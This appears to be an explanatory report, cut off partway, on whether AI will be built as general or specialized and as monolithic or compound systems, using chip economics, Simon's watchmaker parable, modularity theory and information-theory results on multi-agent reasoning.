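# General or Specialized: What the History of Technology Suggests About Future AI Architectures

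## The question and the two distinctions behind it

Most widely used AI products run on large language models, which are programs trained on an enormous amount of text to continue a passage one fragment at a time. One model can translate a letter, debug a program and explain a blood test, though nobody built it specifically for any of those jobs. Some of the people who build, sell and study AI expect one large general model to do most AI work. Others expect developers to assemble systems from many models, tools and specialists, with or without a large general model among them.

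The argument predates today's products. Eric Drexler held in 2019 that advanced AI would arrive as a range of services instead of one all-purpose agent. Raghu, Schmidt and Zaharia made the argument more specific in *Does one large model rule them all?*, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. They asked whether fewer than five organizations, each with a large general model, would dominate the field, and whether those models would be the critical component of every significant AI product. They answered no to both. They predicted that specialized systems would take the most valuable work, such as coding assistance and search, because every small gain in quality is worthwhile there. General models would handle the many uncommon tasks for which nobody would build a dedicated system. They allowed for a few very expensive general models that rivals could not cheaply copy, provided that usefulness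 kept rising in proportion to cost.

Nearly everyone who takes a public position on this question has a financial stake in the answer. Samaya AI, a start-up, published the Raghu essay on its blog. Zaharia co-founded Databricks, and *The shift from models to compound AI systems*, a later essay by Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024), includes Databricks' own routing product among its recommended tools. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, expects "rich scaffolds that orchestrate multiple models", according to Chambers in *Microsoft highlights AI agents, security and infrastructure as 2026 priorities*, and VentureBeat reported that Microsoft's cloud platform offers more than 11,000 models from many makers. The companies that train the largest models have the opposite financial interest. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has committed to roughly $800 billion of computing, according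 to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Matt Rogers, co-founder and chief executive of the company Mill, told Axios for *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential".

Commercial interest doesn't predict opinion perfectly, though. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, which sells large general models, yet Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes him as preferring "a trillion AIs of slightly superhuman intelligence" to one vastly smarter system. Altman argues that a society of many minds stays robust because its members check one another. Preferring many AIs isn't the same as preferring specialized ones, since all trillion could be copies of the same general model.

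### Some vocabulary

A *model* here is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called *parameters*. The largest models have trillions. *Training* adjusts those numbers, example by example, until the outputs are good enough. Language models take in and produce text as *tokens*, fragments that average about three quarters of an English word, and developers usually pay by the token. *Inference* means running the finished model, and its costs are quite different from those of training. Gryc (2026), in *Kimi K3, Qwen 3.8, and Anthropic's (potential) Unravelling*, explains that building a large model requires huge spending on researchers, chips and electricity, while the cost of each further use is mostly computing and power.

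Developers can also change a model after its first training. *Fine-tuning* trains it further on examples from a chosen domain, such as contracts. *Distillation* trains a second model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of a stronger one to transfer some of its ability at a lower running cost. An *open-weight* model is one whose maker has released the parameters for download, so anyone with the hardware can modify it. An *agent* is a model that repeatedly picks an action, carries it out with a tool such as a web browser, and uses the result to pick the next action. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general models available at a given time.

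### Scope and structure

"One model or many?" combines two questions, one about scope and one about structure. Scope is the range of tasks a system does. A general system is built for many kinds of task, while a specialized system is built or tuned for a narrow set and loses some performance on other tasks as a result. Structure is the number of parts that do the work.

Scope is hard to measure because tasks have no natural unit. In *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025) imagine a language model that translates messages on a social network. Whether it looks broad or narrow depends on whether its use case is described as "social media", "translation" or merely "predicting the next token". They call a system general if outside users can ask it to do a large number of tasks, though they admit this test is not fully rigorous. The test does not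 depend on what is inside the system, so a recommender that offers one service can be specialised even if it has trillions of parameters, just as a firm with a single product still employs accountants and salespeople.

Part of the dispute over the word "general" is about universality, a much stronger property. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that not even humans are general, since evolution fitted people to a tiny share of all possible problems. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. A forecast about products doesn't have to settle that dispute, because nobody in it needs a model that handles every computable task, and the paper's appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem is strongest against that ambition. The paper's other distinction,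 between focusing on one task and relying on hand-built expert knowledge about it, is more useful here. The paper accepts that methods that scale with computing power tend to beat methods that rely on such knowledge. But the builders of a protein-folding system may still gain by working on nothing else, even if they need to know less and less about proteins.

The structural distinction is between compound and monolithic systems. In the standard definition, from Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues, a compound system tackles a task with several interacting components, such as repeated model calls, search systems or outside tools. In a monolithic system, one model does the work from input to output. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (Gravara, Stanisic and Nastic, 2026) describes the monolithic case as a choice the developer makes once,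 after which every input, easy or hard, takes the same path through the same model. The paper sorts the compound alternatives into eight patterns. For example, a "sampler" draws many answers and selects among them, and a "verifier" checks an answer and sends it back if it fails.

Nothing in either definition of structure mentions scope, so all four combinations can exist.

| | Monolithic | Compound |
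|---|---|---|
| **General** | One frontier model answering alone | A team of copies of one frontier model |
| **Specialized** | A protein-structure predictor | A pipeline of narrow components |

The protein predictor is AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, which Goldfeder and colleagues treat as the prime example of a specialist. AlphaFold relies on a separate program to look up related proteins first, but a single network does the predicting. For the pipeline, Raghu and colleagues point to self-driving cars as companies built them at the time, with separate components for planning, detecting objects, and labelling and generating data. The team of copies can be very simple. When Google reported an early Gemini model's score on a well-known knowledge test, it sampled 32 answers per question from the same model and used the most common one if enough of them agreed.

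People routinely conflate scope with structure. Raghu and colleagues contrast "general AI models" with "specialized AI systems", which changes both at once. Their question about fewer than five organizations adds market concentration, which is independent of both, since one company could own a thousand narrow models. Gravara and colleagues describe compound systems as combinations of "specialized AI models", though several of their own patterns work with one general model. The press also mixes the two distinctions. Ewan McMillan, in TechRadar's *Building the case for specialized AI*, argued in August 2026 that specialized AI would outperform general-purpose models. Three months later, Day's *Model chaining slowed AI down. Unified intelligence is how it accelerates* (2026) argued on the same site for unified systems over chains of models. The two headlines are compatible, because one narrow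 model working alone would be both specialized and unified.

So evidence about scope often leaves structure open. If AlphaFold beats every frontier model at predicting protein structures, chemists might use it by itself, or a frontier model might call it as a tool. The benchmark result is consistent with both. Conversely, if a team of ten copies of a model outperforms one copy, dividing the work helped even though no copy was a specialist. The two distinctions are also independent in the design that *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes, a programming agent with five model roles, including acting, thinking, critique and vision. The system's structure is the same whether the developer assigns a different model to each role or specifies nothing, in which case the action model fills them all by default.

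Real comparisons tend to change several things at once. For example, Cursor, which sells an AI programming tool, priced the job of building a web browser from scratch. ChinaTechNews.com's *maxxing puts OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs at risk* (2026) gives the price as a little over $10,000 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 doing all of the work, and $1,339 with the work split between Cursor's own Composer model and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The second arrangement used two models instead of one and had different prices per token, so we can't tell from the totals how much of the saving came from dividing the work and how much from cheaper tokens. Cursor also has a commercial interest in the comparison, because it profits when people use Composer.

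### Four hard cases

Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which a small routing network sends each token to a few blocks of parameters called experts. DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, selects 8 of 256 experts for each token and saves computation by not running the rest. Goldfeder and colleagues think engineers who use this design are admitting that specialization works, though they apply it inside the model.

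The name overstates how specialized the experts are. *DBES* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) fed several such models text from fields including medicine, law and programming and recorded which experts each field activated. On its isolation score, 0 means that a field uses the same experts as the others in the same proportions, and 1 means no overlap at all. A large Qwen model from Alibaba scored 0.58 for medicine and 0.56 for law, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.31 and 0.39. Some models therefore use a fairly distinct set of experts for a field such as medicine, while others share experts more across fields. *DBES* adds that a cleaner division doesn't by itself make a better model.

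This report counts a mixture-of-experts model as general and monolithic because its makers train the router and the experts together as one model, and a customer cannot buy the medical experts separately or swap them for a rival's. Classifying it this way also keeps a prediction by Goldfeder and colleagues testable. They predict that an all-purpose system will lose to a protein specialist unless it "internally recovers specialization". If internal routing counted as specialization, a win by a general model would confirm the prediction too, and no result could count against it.

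A model that calls a calculator is a compound system by the definition of Zaharia and colleagues, and it fits a pattern that Gravara and colleagues call the "tool executor". This classification is correct but proves very little. ChatGPT could already browse the web and run code in early 2024, so on a literal reading the monolithic forecast had failed before most people heard of it. Those who expect one big model to do most of the work surely don't mean that it will do long division without tools. It is more informative to ask whether a second *model* does any of the reasoning, and later comparisons of compound systems need to distinguish "one model with tools" from "several models".

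**A router choosing among models.** A router inspects each request and sends it to one of several models. It differs from a cascade, which tries a cheap model first and escalates if the answer looks poor. Any single answer may come from one model, but the system is compound because it holds several, though customers may not notice. Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, describes how Google's Gemini agent picks a model itself, and Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) mentions safeguards in Anthropic's models that route some requests to more restricted responses. Unlike the experts inside DeepSeek-R1, the models behind a router are separate products, which is why Mills (2026), in *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs*, can describe routing as turning models into interchangeable commodities. A system with a router can also differ in scope from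 its parts, since a router in front of fifty narrow models gives users a general system.

A general model fine-tuned for law is still one model, so its structure is easy to classify. Its scope is specialized if tuning made it better at law but worse at other subjects, such as chemistry, and general if it lost nothing. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets a stricter standard for domain-specialized language models, requiring intentional domain restriction, depth over breadth, grounded knowledge and bounded competence. A tuned legal model would probably fail the last requirement, because it will still produce a recipe. Under El-Mhamdi and colleagues' test, the same model could count as specialized if a firm put it behind a form that only reviews leases, since outside users could then ask it for only one thing. This report goes by the trade-off in performance. Even when the tuned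 model beats its untuned parent on legal questions, only the last step of its training was specialized, and the next general model may be better than both.

### What it would mean to win

A forecast that one kind of system will "win" can mean that it will perform best, that it will do an adequate job for the least money, or that it will have the largest share of use. Often no single system does all three. In Gravara and colleagues' three case studies (object detection, question answering and mathematical reasoning), compound systems came within 2.5 to 4 percentage points of the monolithic model's accuracy while cutting cost by up to 71% and delay by up to 60%. The monolithic model was more accurate, but a buyer who can accept a few more errors would save money with a compound system, at least in the best configurations. The saving is possible because work varies in difficulty. On a set of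 100 school mathematics problems, a small model running on a modest local chip solved 78, while the other 22 needed models that cost up to a hundred times as much per question.

Cost also needs care because a cheaper model can still be a general one. The ChinaTechNews.com article, citing *Fortune*, puts 750,000 words of output at $50 from Anthropic's Fable and about 87 cents from DeepSeek's V4-Pro. A Cursor executive compares using the top model for routine work to taking a Lamborghini out for milk. But V4-Pro is a general model too, so a company that moves its routine work there saves money without adopting a specialized model.

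Share of use is the loosest of the three, because it depends on what one counts. The Information's *Leading-Edge AI Models Are Losing Their Allure With Developers* reports a shift away from the strongest models, though they may still perform best. At the prices above, DeepSeek could sell fifty times as many words as Anthropic and take in less money, so DeepSeek would have the larger share by words and Anthropic by revenue. A system can also matter a good deal with a small share by any measure. Patience argues that open-weight models can set the market's prices without winning it, because anyone selling a better model has to price it against a free one that is good enough.

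## Economic models of when specialized technology pays

Anyone who buys a specialized product instead of a general one is betting that the general one won't catch up too soon. Economists studied this bet for computer chips before language models had much commercial importance. They explained how buyers can favour general products for decades and then switch to specialized ones, and they gave a formula for when the switch happens.

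### The general purpose technology cycle

In the 1990s the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg developed the idea of a *general purpose technology*. *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes* (Vannuccini and Prytkova, 2021) gives the usual definition. Such a technology has uses in many industries, keeps improving quickly, and makes innovation more worthwhile in the industries that use it. A cheaper chip, for example, gives a car maker a reason to develop electronic engine controls, and the car maker's orders then give the chip maker a reason to improve the chip.

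Computer chips are the standard example. The first computers cost so much that only a few buyers, such as the military and the space programme, could justify them. Their orders paid for better and cheaper chips, which attracted new industries, whose orders paid for the next improvement. The cycle lasted for decades because there was always another industry left to computerize. But the best decision for chip makers depends on what their customers do, and vice versa, so the feedback can also run the other way. If either side invests less, the other has less reason to invest.

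*The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018) argues that this reversal has begun. It uses the term *universal* processors for chips that can run almost any program, such as CPUs. Their decline starts with slower progress. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, these chips' performance per dollar improved by 48% a year from 2000 to 2004, but by only 8% a year from 2008 to 2013. Over ten years, 48% annual growth multiplies performance per dollar by about 50, while 8% slightly more than doubles it.

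People keep their computers longer when new chips are only slightly better than old ones. Intel's chief executive said in 2016 that customers were replacing theirs every five to six years, up from every four. Lower demand is a serious problem for an industry with high fixed costs. A leading-edge chip factory cost about $7 billion by 2017, and that cost had risen by 11% a year for 25 years, while the semiconductor market grew by about 5% a year. Between 2002 and 2016, the number of manufacturers with leading-edge factories fell from 25 to 4. Each remaining manufacturer could spread its costs over a bigger share of the market, but that relief can't continue once there are no more companies left to drop out.

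Customers who would gain most from specialized chips now have less reason to wait for the next universal one. When they leave, their money no longer pays for improvements to universal chips, so progress slows further and more customers leave. Thompson and Spanuth expect computing to split into a "fast lane" of applications with their own powerful chips and a "slow lane" of applications that stay on universal ones. For example, a small laboratory whose software only runs on CPUs loses out when banks and film studios switch to specialized chips, because their purchases no longer help fund better CPUs.

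### The break-even formula

To find out when a customer should switch, Thompson and Spanuth compare two ways of spending the same money. A specialized processor has constant performance *Ps*. A universal processor starts at a lower performance, *Pu*, but also costs less, so for the price of one specialized processor the customer could buy a series of universal ones, each better than the last. *T* is the number of years that this series would last. The specialized processor is the better purchase if it does at least as much computing over those *T* years:

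Ps × T ≥ ∫₀ᵀ Pu·e^(rt) dt

Here *r* is the continuous rate of improvement, equal to ln(1 + λ) if universal processors improve by a fraction λ each year. Solving the integral gives Pu × (e^(rT) − 1) / r, and dividing both sides by Pu × T gives the break-even condition:

Ps / Pu ≥ (e^(rT) − 1) / (rT)

The right-hand side is the average performance of the universal processors over the whole period, as a multiple of their starting performance. If universal processors improve by 48% a year for five years, they end up 7.1 times as fast as at the start and average 3.1 times their starting speed. A specialized chip therefore has to be at least 3.1 times as fast as a universal processor at the start to be worth buying. If universal processors improve by only 8% a year, they average 1.2 times their starting speed, and a specialized chip with a 20% or 25% advantage is already worth buying.

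*T* depends on how many specialized chips the maker can sell, because the cost of designing them is spread across all of them. Thompson and Spanuth estimate that fixed cost at about $30 million with older manufacturing technology, and the cost of producing each additional chip at about $50. They assume that a universal chip also costs $50 to produce, plus $50 in fixed costs, and lasts four years. With those figures, their formula for *T* reduces to 2 + 1,200,000/N years, where *N* is the number of specialized chips. The five-year example therefore corresponds to 400,000 specialized chips, each costing 25% more than a universal one.

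Combining the two formulas gives the smallest production run at which specialization pays. The table also shows the value of *T* that each run implies.

| Speed-up from specializing | Chips needed at 48% a year | Implied *T* | Chips needed at 8% a year | Implied *T* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100x | 83,000 | 16 years | 15,000 | 82 years |
| 10x | 167,000 | 9 years | 27,000 | 46 years |
| 2x | 1,000,000 | 3 years | 81,000 | 17 years |

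In the early 2000s, an application with a market of about 83,000 chips needed a hundredfold speed-up to justify designing a specialized chip, but ten years later a twofold speed-up was enough. Thompson and Spanuth consider 10x more realistic than 100x for most applications that suit specialized hardware. At 10x, the market needed shrank to about a sixth of its former size.

The smallest numbers shouldn't be taken literally, because they imply unrealistically long periods of use. With only 15,000 chips, each one costs over 20 times as much as a universal chip, and the calculation assumes that the customer will use it for 82 years, which nobody does, while universal chips improve by a steady 8% a year. The formula also leaves out the option of spending the same money on 20 universal chips and running them side by side. The direction of the effect is much more certain than the exact volumes.

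Rewriting software adds to the fixed cost. At the $11 per line that Thompson and Spanuth assume, moving a program of 100,000 lines to a new kind of chip costs about $1 million, and moving one the size of Microsoft Office would cost about $500 million. This expense keeps customers on universal chips at first, but once they have switched, it also discourages them from moving back, so a temporary slowdown in general technology can cause a lasting loss of customers.

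The model also helps explain why household motors developed differently from computers. Around 1917, Hamilton-Beach sold a home motor for $11.50 that could power several existing appliances, when a sewing machine with its own motor cost $35. Motors never improved fast enough for one cheap design to suit both a small fan and a blender, so manufacturers eventually put a different motor in each appliance.

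### When buyers value flexibility

Prytkova and Vannuccini (2020), in *On the Basis of Brain*, object that Thompson and Spanuth treat speed as the only thing customers want, when customers also care how much software a chip can run. In their own model, a chip's value is its efficiency (computing per watt) multiplied by the share of all software that it supports. In their example, the universal chip runs 93% of software and the specialized one 14.5%, so the specialized chip has to be 6.4 times as efficient to be worth as much. If programmers write more software for it, so that it runs 28% while the universal chip runs 86%, it needs to be only 3.1 times as efficient. The numbers are hypothetical, but the mechanism matters for AI too, because a specialized system can gain customers by handling more tasks as well as by getting better at its one task.

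Their other objection is that universal and specialized processors don't have to compete. A manufacturer can put both on a single chip, as Apple does with the M1, which combines general cores, graphics cores and cores for neural networks. Prytkova and Vannuccini call this a platform chip. They expect the market to fragment if each customer mostly runs one kind of computation, and platform chips to do well if most customers run a mixture. Customers who run a mixture are easy to find. Thompson and Spanuth themselves report that universal processors took up less than 20% of the area of an iPhone chip, yet people buy an iPhone because it does so many things.

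The iPhone chip is made up largely of specialized circuits, but customers buy it as part of a general-purpose product. In terms of scope and structure, it is a general system with a compound structure. This makes it hard to use chips as evidence for specialized AI products.

### The same arithmetic for AI

The price of a given level of performance is falling much faster for general AI models than it ever did for universal chips. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that since 2023 the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The estimate uses the lowest cost of reaching various scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, illustrate the rate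 with a $50,000 car, which would cost $296 two years later. By their figures, the price of DNA sequencing fell only a quarter as fast.

The break-even formula gives the advantage a specialized model needs at launch. Suppose a company builds a specialized model and never updates it, so its work per dollar stays constant, while that of general models grows 13-fold a year. Over the first year, general models average (13 − 1) / ln 13, or about 4.7, times their starting work per dollar. The specialized model must therefore do about 4.7 times as much work per dollar as general models at launch, or the company would have done better with general models over the year. The requirement is about 2.0 times over six months and about 33 times over two years.

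This illustrates how quickly the requirement grows, but it isn't a reliable rule for buying models, partly because estimates of the price decline vary enormously. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an earlier Epoch AI finding that prices fell between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. It also cites a measure of the cost per correct answer that fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and only 3.23-fold on a harder one. At 3.23-fold, a frozen specialist needs to be 1.9 times better value to pay over a year. At 24.5-fold, it needs to be 7.3 times better. A company would have to know the rate for its own kind of work, and an insurer can't learn much about the rate for insurance claims from a benchmark of competition mathematics.

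The formula also assumes that customers can always use more output, which made sense for computing power but is often false for AI. A hospital, for example, has a certain number of scans to read, however cheap the model is. If the amount of work is fixed, the right comparison is between total bills. Falling prices then matter less, because most of the general model's bill comes early in the year, when it is still expensive. The specialized model needs to be about 2.8 times cheaper at the start to break even over a year, instead of 4.7 times.

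Customers can also stop using a model much more easily than they can get rid of a warehouse of chips. A specialized model that starts out 4.7 times better value stays ahead for about seven months at Epoch's rate, and a customer who pays by the token can then leave. The developer therefore has to earn back the model's cost before general models catch up, and may not manage to even if the model is the better product at launch.

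The strongest objection to this calculation is that a specialist can be updated. Many specialized models are fine-tuned versions of general ones, and when a better general model comes out, the developer can repeat the tuning on it. Goldfeder and colleagues similarly write that specialized systems can improve along with AI as a whole. Retuning is also far cheaper than designing a new chip. If the tuned model keeps the same relative advantage each time, the choice depends on whether that advantage is worth the cost of retuning, not on how fast general models improve.

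Fast progress still hurts the specialist in this case because it shrinks the savings. Suppose a firm spends $1 million a year on a general model and could do the same work with a tuned version for $750,000. It can afford to spend up to $250,000 on tuning. If prices fall 13-fold in a year, the same work then costs about $77,000, and saving a quarter of that pays for only about $19,000 of tuning. For tuning to still pay, the firm would need much more work for the model or cheaper tuning. An advantage in accuracy holds up better than an advantage in cost, because cheaper tokens don't make a mistake in a contract less expensive. Whether tuned models keep their advantage in accuracy when a new general model arrives has to be tested, and some have lost it.

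This arithmetic applies only where general models can do the task. A protein-structure predictor like AlphaFold isn't a tuned language model and doesn't compete with one on price. The threat to such a specialized system is that a general model will one day learn the task, and we can't predict when from trends in the cost of existing abilities.

Thompson and Spanuth's argument about financing also applies only partly to AI. A company that replaces CPUs with its own chips stops paying for better CPUs. A company that tunes OpenAI's model through OpenAI's service still pays OpenAI, which helps fund the next general model. But if it tunes an open-weight model on its own hardware, the model's developer earns nothing. Funding for general models is therefore most at risk if customers move to specialized models built on free ones, though moving to free general models would do just as much damage.

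Vannuccini and Prytkova doubt that AI is a general purpose technology. They think it is a large technical system, closer to infrastructure such as the internet, in which algorithms, computing power and data each have their own market. If they are right, much of the feedback between sales and improvement happens in the infrastructure. General and specialized models run on many of the same chips in the same data centres, and both kinds of customer help pay for them. AI as a whole could then keep getting cheaper whichever kind of model people prefer, which was not true of universal processors once their best customers had left.

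### The argument that specialization wins anyway

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that specialists will win because every system has limited resources, and one that spends them all on a single task should beat one that spreads them over many. This argument doesn't depend on the rate of progress. If a system divided a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, each would get none. The researchers find the same pattern in biology, where an organism with traits for several environments never has the ideal combination for any one of them, and in markets, where competition eliminates firms that fall below the necessary standard.

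They support this with the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published for optimization in 1997. The theorem is roughly that no method of learning or searching beats any other on average across all possible problems. For example, suppose a program is given the answers to two yes-or-no questions and has to guess the answer to a third. There are eight possible sets of answers. Whatever the first two answers are, two of the eight sets match them, one with "yes" as the third answer and one with "no". Averaged over all eight sets, every guessing strategy is right half the time, including "always say yes" and "copy the previous answer".

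A strategy can do better only if some sets of answers are more likely than others and the strategy suits the likely ones. For example, "copy the previous answer" works well if answers tend to come in runs. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that an algorithm outperforms others by fitting its target problem, and they infer that a narrower target allows a bigger gain.

The theorem is correct but gives little support to that inference, because its average counts every conceivable problem equally, and almost all conceivable problems are random noise that nobody would want to solve. The tasks people pay for come from one regular world, in which objects persist, causes come before effects, and people write in grammatical sentences. A general model that has learned these regularities can beat another model on every task that anyone cares about without violating the theorem. The theorem also does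 not favour specialists over generalists. AlphaFold, a specialist, would do no better than chance if its results were averaged over every conceivable relation between a protein's sequence and its shape. It succeeds because real proteins follow regular patterns, and the theorem does not address how wide a range of patterns one model can learn.

The argument from limited resources has a similar gap, because it assumes that effort spent on one task does nothing for the others. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training a model on several tasks can improve its performance when the tasks share an underlying structure. But they emphasize *negative transfer*, in which performance gets worse because tasks compete for the same parameters or push them in conflicting directions. Recent progress is stronger evidence for the improvements. As recently as 2021, Vannuccini and Prytkova described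 neural networks as tied to the task they perform, with rare exceptions. Language models have since learned translation, programming and much else largely from predicting text, which would be very hard to explain if those tasks had little in common.

A general model may need only a little transfer between tasks to beat a specialist. Suppose it covers 100 tasks and has 100 times the training budget of a specialist in one of them. If nothing transfers, the general model spends as much on each task as the specialist does, and the two tie. If 2% of the effort spent on each of the other 99 tasks carries over, the general model's effective effort on the specialist's task is about three times the specialist's. But if each of the other tasks does harm equal to 0.5% of the effort spent on it, the general model's effective effort falls to about half the specialist's. These numbers are invented, and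 real transfer varies from one pair of tasks to the next, but they illustrate how small amounts of transfer, helpful or harmful, can decide the result when the general model has a much larger budget.

The budget is also where the comparison with biology fails. An animal that can live in ten habitats doesn't get ten times as much food to grow its body, but a model that sells in ten industries earns more money for training, as in the general purpose technology cycle. A general model can therefore be somewhat inefficient at each task, as long as revenue from its extra customers covers the added cost.

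Goldfeder and colleagues sum up their position by saying that one AI should fold our proteins and a different one our laundry. Their argument is strongest for pairs of tasks like these, which have almost nothing in common. It is much weaker for reviewing leases and reviewing insurance policies, where a model has to read the same language and apply many of the same legal ideas. A great deal of paid office work looks more like the second pair.

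## Theories of when dividing a system into parts helps

Theories about structure deal with when it helps to divide a piece of work, whereas the economics of chips is mainly about scope. One of the oldest theories still in use is a parable from the social scientist Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose customers keep interrupting them with phone calls.

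### The two watchmakers

Tempus and Hora both build watches of about 1,000 parts. If Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, the watch falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch. He makes 111 small assemblies per watch (100 + 10 + 1), and a phone call ruins only the one he is working on.

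Suppose there is a 1% chance of a call each time a watchmaker adds a part. Tempus finishes any given attempt with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. To get *n* parts in a row without a call, a watchmaker has to place this many parts on average, including the ones he loses:

(0.99⁻ⁿ − 1) / 0.01

For Tempus, with *n* = 1,000, this comes to about 2.3 million parts per watch. For Hora, with *n* = 10, it is about 10.6 parts per assembly, or about 1,170 for all 111 assemblies in a watch. Tempus therefore does roughly 2,000 times as much work. Simon put the ratio at 4,000 because he counted only five parts for each of Hora's attempts, but nine in ten attempts succeed and use all ten parts. When he applied the parable to biological evolution, he told readers not to take the figure seriously.

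Hora's method adds steps, since he has to join his subassemblies as well as build them. If the phone never rang, he would place 1,110 pieces per watch and Tempus would place 1,000. The two methods take the same amount of work when the phone rings about once per 5,000 parts.

In an AI system, the phone call corresponds to an error that ruins all work since the last secure point. The parable predicts that division will help most on long tasks with frequent errors, provided that finished parts don't have to be redone. A program made of functions that a developer can test separately fits this description, but a novel fits it badly because a problem in the last chapter may force changes to the first. Evidence that agents complete very long, error-prone tasks just as reliably without secure intermediate results would count against the theory.

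Hora works alone, though. His advantage comes from stable subassemblies, and a single AI agent could get the same advantage by saving its finished work to a file.

### Options and good-enough performance

Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark described another benefit of division in *Design Rules* (2000). They define modules as parts that designers can change independently, as long as each keeps to an agreed interface. Each module gives the product's owner what finance calls an option, because the owner can try a new version of that part and keep it only if it is better.

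Suppose a product has two parts, and a redesign of either part is equally likely to add or subtract $1 million of value. If the parts are inseparable, the company has to accept both redesigns or neither. It gains $2 million when both succeed, which happens a quarter of the time, and otherwise gains nothing, so the option to redesign is worth $500,000 on average. If the parts are separate modules, the company can keep each success and discard each failure, and the two options are worth $1 million together. In Baldwin and Clark's general model, where the results of redesigns follow independent bell curves and the total uncertainty is fixed, dividing a product into *n* modules multiplies the option value by √*n*. The company has to weigh that gain against the cost of designing the interfaces and testing the combinations.

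Applied to AI, the theory favours compound systems when different models improve at different things at unpredictable times, because a developer can then use the best current model for each job. This advantage depends on the improvements being independent. If both redesigns in the example always succeeded or failed together, the options would be worth $1 million whether or not the parts were separable. A new frontier model that is better than the last one at programming, translation and law comes close to that case. The argument for compound systems would also be weaker if replacing one model regularly broke the rest of the system, for example because developers had tuned the other parts to the old model's behaviour.

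Clayton Christensen and Michael Raynor argued in *The Innovator's Solution* (2003) that integrated designs win while products fall short of what customers need, because standard interfaces limit how closely engineers can fit the parts to each other and so reduce performance. Once a product is good enough, customers stop paying for further improvement and care more about price, convenience and customization, which gives modular suppliers the advantage.

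Christensen's theory predicts tightly integrated systems for work that AI still does badly, and mixtures of interchangeable models for routine work such as sorting email. Both could exist at the same time. A product is integrated if one company develops the model and its surrounding software together, even if several agents run inside it. The theory would be wrong if combinations of separately made parts consistently did best on the hardest tasks, or if customers kept paying extra for integrated products long after cheap combinations were good enough. Testing it requires defining "good enough" before looking at what customers buy, because otherwise the definition could be adjusted to fit any result.

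### What information theory rules out

More recently, researchers have tried to settle the question for AI agents with proofs. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, begin with the data processing inequality, a standard theorem that processing data cannot add information about its source. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything a single agent can see, and *M* a summary that one agent writes from *C* and sends to another. Mutual information, written *I*, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Since *M* comes only from *C*,

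I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

An agent that sees *C* could write the same summary itself and then answer exactly as the second agent would. Its lowest achievable error rate is therefore no higher than the second agent's.

If several agents' private evidence reveals nothing about the answer beyond what they all share, neither does their discussion (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026, in *PACE*, Proposition 3.1). For example, five agents given only the same exam question cannot supply a missing fact by debating it. Discussion can be essential when agents hold different evidence. If three agents each hold a random 0 or 1 and must determine whether the sum is odd, any two who pool their numbers still learn nothing about the answer, but all three together can determine it.

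Both results concern an ideal reasoner who draws every possible conclusion from the evidence. If a 600-digit number is the product of two primes, a note listing those primes gives this reasoner no new information, because the number already determines them. The note would still be extremely useful to anyone who can't do the factoring, and neither result accounts for this kind of help. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi accordingly points out that the proposition doesn't establish how debate compares with other uses of the same computation.

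Tran and Kiela also note that their result depends on the single agent making perfect use of its context, the text it has in view. If the agent in effect works from a degraded version of *C*, the inequality no longer guarantees it an advantage over the summary *M*, because *M* was made from the original *C*. Agents that each read thirty pages carefully may together preserve more of a 300-page file than one agent that loses track halfway through.

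*On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) splits a planner's failure rate into two parts, V(H) + e(H), where *H* is the information the planner has. V is the lowest failure rate possible with that information, and e is the extra failure from using it badly. More calculation can lower e, but only new information can lower V. If perfect reasoning from the same information would be right 95% of the time and the actual model is right 70% of the time, dividing the system into parts might recover up to 25 percentage points without any new information.

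There are limits on computation too, but they are weaker. Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, study an idealized transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. They prove that one agent can reproduce any team's work by simulating each member in turn, with at most a constant factor more computation. A team can still save time on some tasks. For example, ten agents can work out whether a light is on after 1,000 instructions, each "flip" or "leave", by each counting the flips in 100 instructions and then combining the results. Ten agents don't help much with "who is the friend of the boss of Ben?", because no agent can look up the friend until the boss has been identified. The idealized transformer makes no mistakes, however, so these theorems don't show whether division makes a real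 model more accurate.

### Attention against handoffs

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, October 2026) models this kind of mistake. It compares how much accuracy a single agent loses as its context fills up and how much a team loses at each handoff, when one agent passes a summary of its work to another.

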